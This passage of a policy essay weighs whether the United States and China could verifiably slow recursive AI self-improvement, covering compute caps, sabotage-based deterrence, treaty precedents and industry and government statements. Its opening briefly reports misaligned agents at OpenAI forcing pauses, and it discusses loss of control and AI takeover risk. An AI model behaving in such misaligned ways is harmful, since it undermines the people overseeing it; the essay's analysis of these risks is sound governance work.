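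He adds that going slower may not take much longer, since accidents cause delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and the company notified more than 100 organisations about the behaviour of its misaligned agents.

Parrack's figures support a substantial American slowdown, but capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power would use up slightly more than the whole American advantage. Suppose that the Chinese laboratory uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, as Larsen and Dean's example company does. An American laboratory with 3.5 times as much computing power would match it by using about 18%. Under a 15% cap, the American laboratory would have only about four fifths as much computing power for this research as its unrestricted rival.

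Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and the United States did not. Suppose four American laboratories split the country's 9 units equally, so that each has 2.25. Under a 15% cap, each could spend about 0.34 units on research, while a single Chinese project could spend 0.64. The American laboratories could avoid this disadvantage by sharing research, but then a gain in one would reach all of them, speeding up the feedback that the cap is supposed to slow.

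josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, takes the opposite view, that a slowdown by one country alone does not work. Hendrycks and colleagues explain why a government might find even a small risk of falling behind unacceptable. If self-improvement produced superintelligence, the country that had it might dominate the others for years or permanently. Officials who believed this might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of the AI in order to avoid losing to a rival. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

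Both arguments depend on how fast self-improvement would be. If a few months' lead in research can turn into an overwhelming advantage, having nine times as many chips may not help the country that arrives second. If progress is more gradual, the country with more chips has time to catch up. Forecasts of takeoff speed are not good enough to rule out either case. But the security problem weakens the argument for racing in both cases, because a lead would be of little use if a rival could steal it.

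### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that treaties alone can restrain states. They argue that a moratorium without verification would be ineffective, because each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret and so would continue too. Armed forces also want some of the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the moratorium.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states will instead threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to achieve dominance or lose control of its AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks. The threats escalate from espionage and covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. They believe this kind of deterrence already exists by default because data centres are difficult to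 protect.

Conitzer's games suggest that such a threat works only if the project's owner also loses something when the project is sabotaged. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, going ahead alone is worth 0.25. If a rival would sabotage the project half the time, cancelling both its benefit and its risk, going ahead is worth 0.125 on average, which is still better than nothing. To deter the project, the owner's loss from sabotage would have to be more than 0.25, for example in wasted chips or retaliation against other assets.

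The rival must also notice the project in time. A huge new data centre is visible, but the self-improvement that a firewall is meant to stop may look like ordinary engineering on computers that also serve customers. Since progress comes in many small steps, the rival would have to decide which step justifies an attack. It could attack a harmless service by mistake or wait too long.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise these dangers and want states to agree on what counts as escalation, keep data centres away from cities, and distinguish destabilising projects from everyday AI services. They also think the threat would give states leverage to demand inspections. Their precedents include the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable, and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. This kind of deterrence would need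 much of the same monitoring as a treaty, and mistakes could do far more harm.

### One treaty without inspectors and one with them

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors, but a country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

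Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets. AI companies could raise the same objections to an audit of their computing power.

The United States had renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, three years before the convention, partly because its leaders saw little military use for them. That resembles Conitzer's third game, in which a player holds back regardless of what its rival does. The Soviet leadership evidently judged the benefits differently, and the treaty provided no way to detect this.

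The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors visited bases, watched the destruction of missiles and continuously monitored the gates of one factory in each country. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

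Besides having inspectors, the missile treaty was easier to verify because missiles are large and have no civilian use. The limit was also zero, so a single banned missile proved a violation. Biological research is more like AI research, because the same equipment and staff can make a vaccine or a weapon.

A firewall has some features of both the missile treaty and the convention. Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre, as they once counted missiles, but counting is not enough because the same chips can serve customers or train a successor. A complete ban on large training runs would be closest to the missile treaty, while a waiting period would be closer to the convention because it lets a company own, run and sell the model and forbids only one use.

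### Who supports building the tools

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the most widely signed statement from inside the industry, with 1,386 signatories from leading AI companies. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Tyler Johnston, of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that so much agreement between staff at different companies was "striking".

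The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it does not ask anyone to slow down. Its reasons are that society may need the option to buy time and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

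In September, 22 national and European leaders and ministers signed the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but nobody from the United States or China. They ask companies for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. They also ask UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. They do not propose a slowdown or say what should happen after such a meeting.

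After a summit in September, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council announced the same arrangements but called the talks an AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The incident channel could build some trust, but it does not restrict research or let either country inspect the other.

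### Who supports using them

Fewer people with power over the leading companies have supported an actual restriction. On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they agreed, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Agreeing with a general call does not commit a company to a particular limit. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) observes that endorsing pacing is very easy, but defending one of the many flawed ways of doing it is much harder.

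*We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) responds to the leaders' call by asking countries to press companies for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, to last until research has made it safe. Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, attributes this demand to the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. He also wants more investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

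The American public seems sympathetic to slower AI development. In an AP-NORC poll that josefely cites, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The question did not mention China or the cost of slowing down, so the poll cannot show how many people would support a particular treaty.

Neither China nor the United States, the two countries whose governments matter most, has endorsed a slowdown. At the September summit, President Xi Jinping urged that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi's position is not a commitment to go slower, and ten days earlier a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry had answered the American executives' calls by warning that "fear-mongering" would disrupt global governance.

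On 8 December a reporter asked the ministry whether China agreed to a coordinated slowdown. *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？* (张, 2026) reports that the spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not answer yes or no. She called for timely improvements to measures that guard against loss of control, and said China supported talks at the UN and a global framework with broad agreement.

Some Chinese advisers are more openly opposed. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. Gao was not announcing government policy, but his view is close to Conitzer's first game, in which the benefits of going ahead outweigh the risks and no treaty is worth signing.

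Better verification could still persuade China or the United States to agree to restrictions, if either government is holding back mainly because it expects the other to cheat. It would not persuade a government that considers the risk small. Larsen and Dean think even a verified 15% cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year it might gain them to negotiate a more durable agreement.
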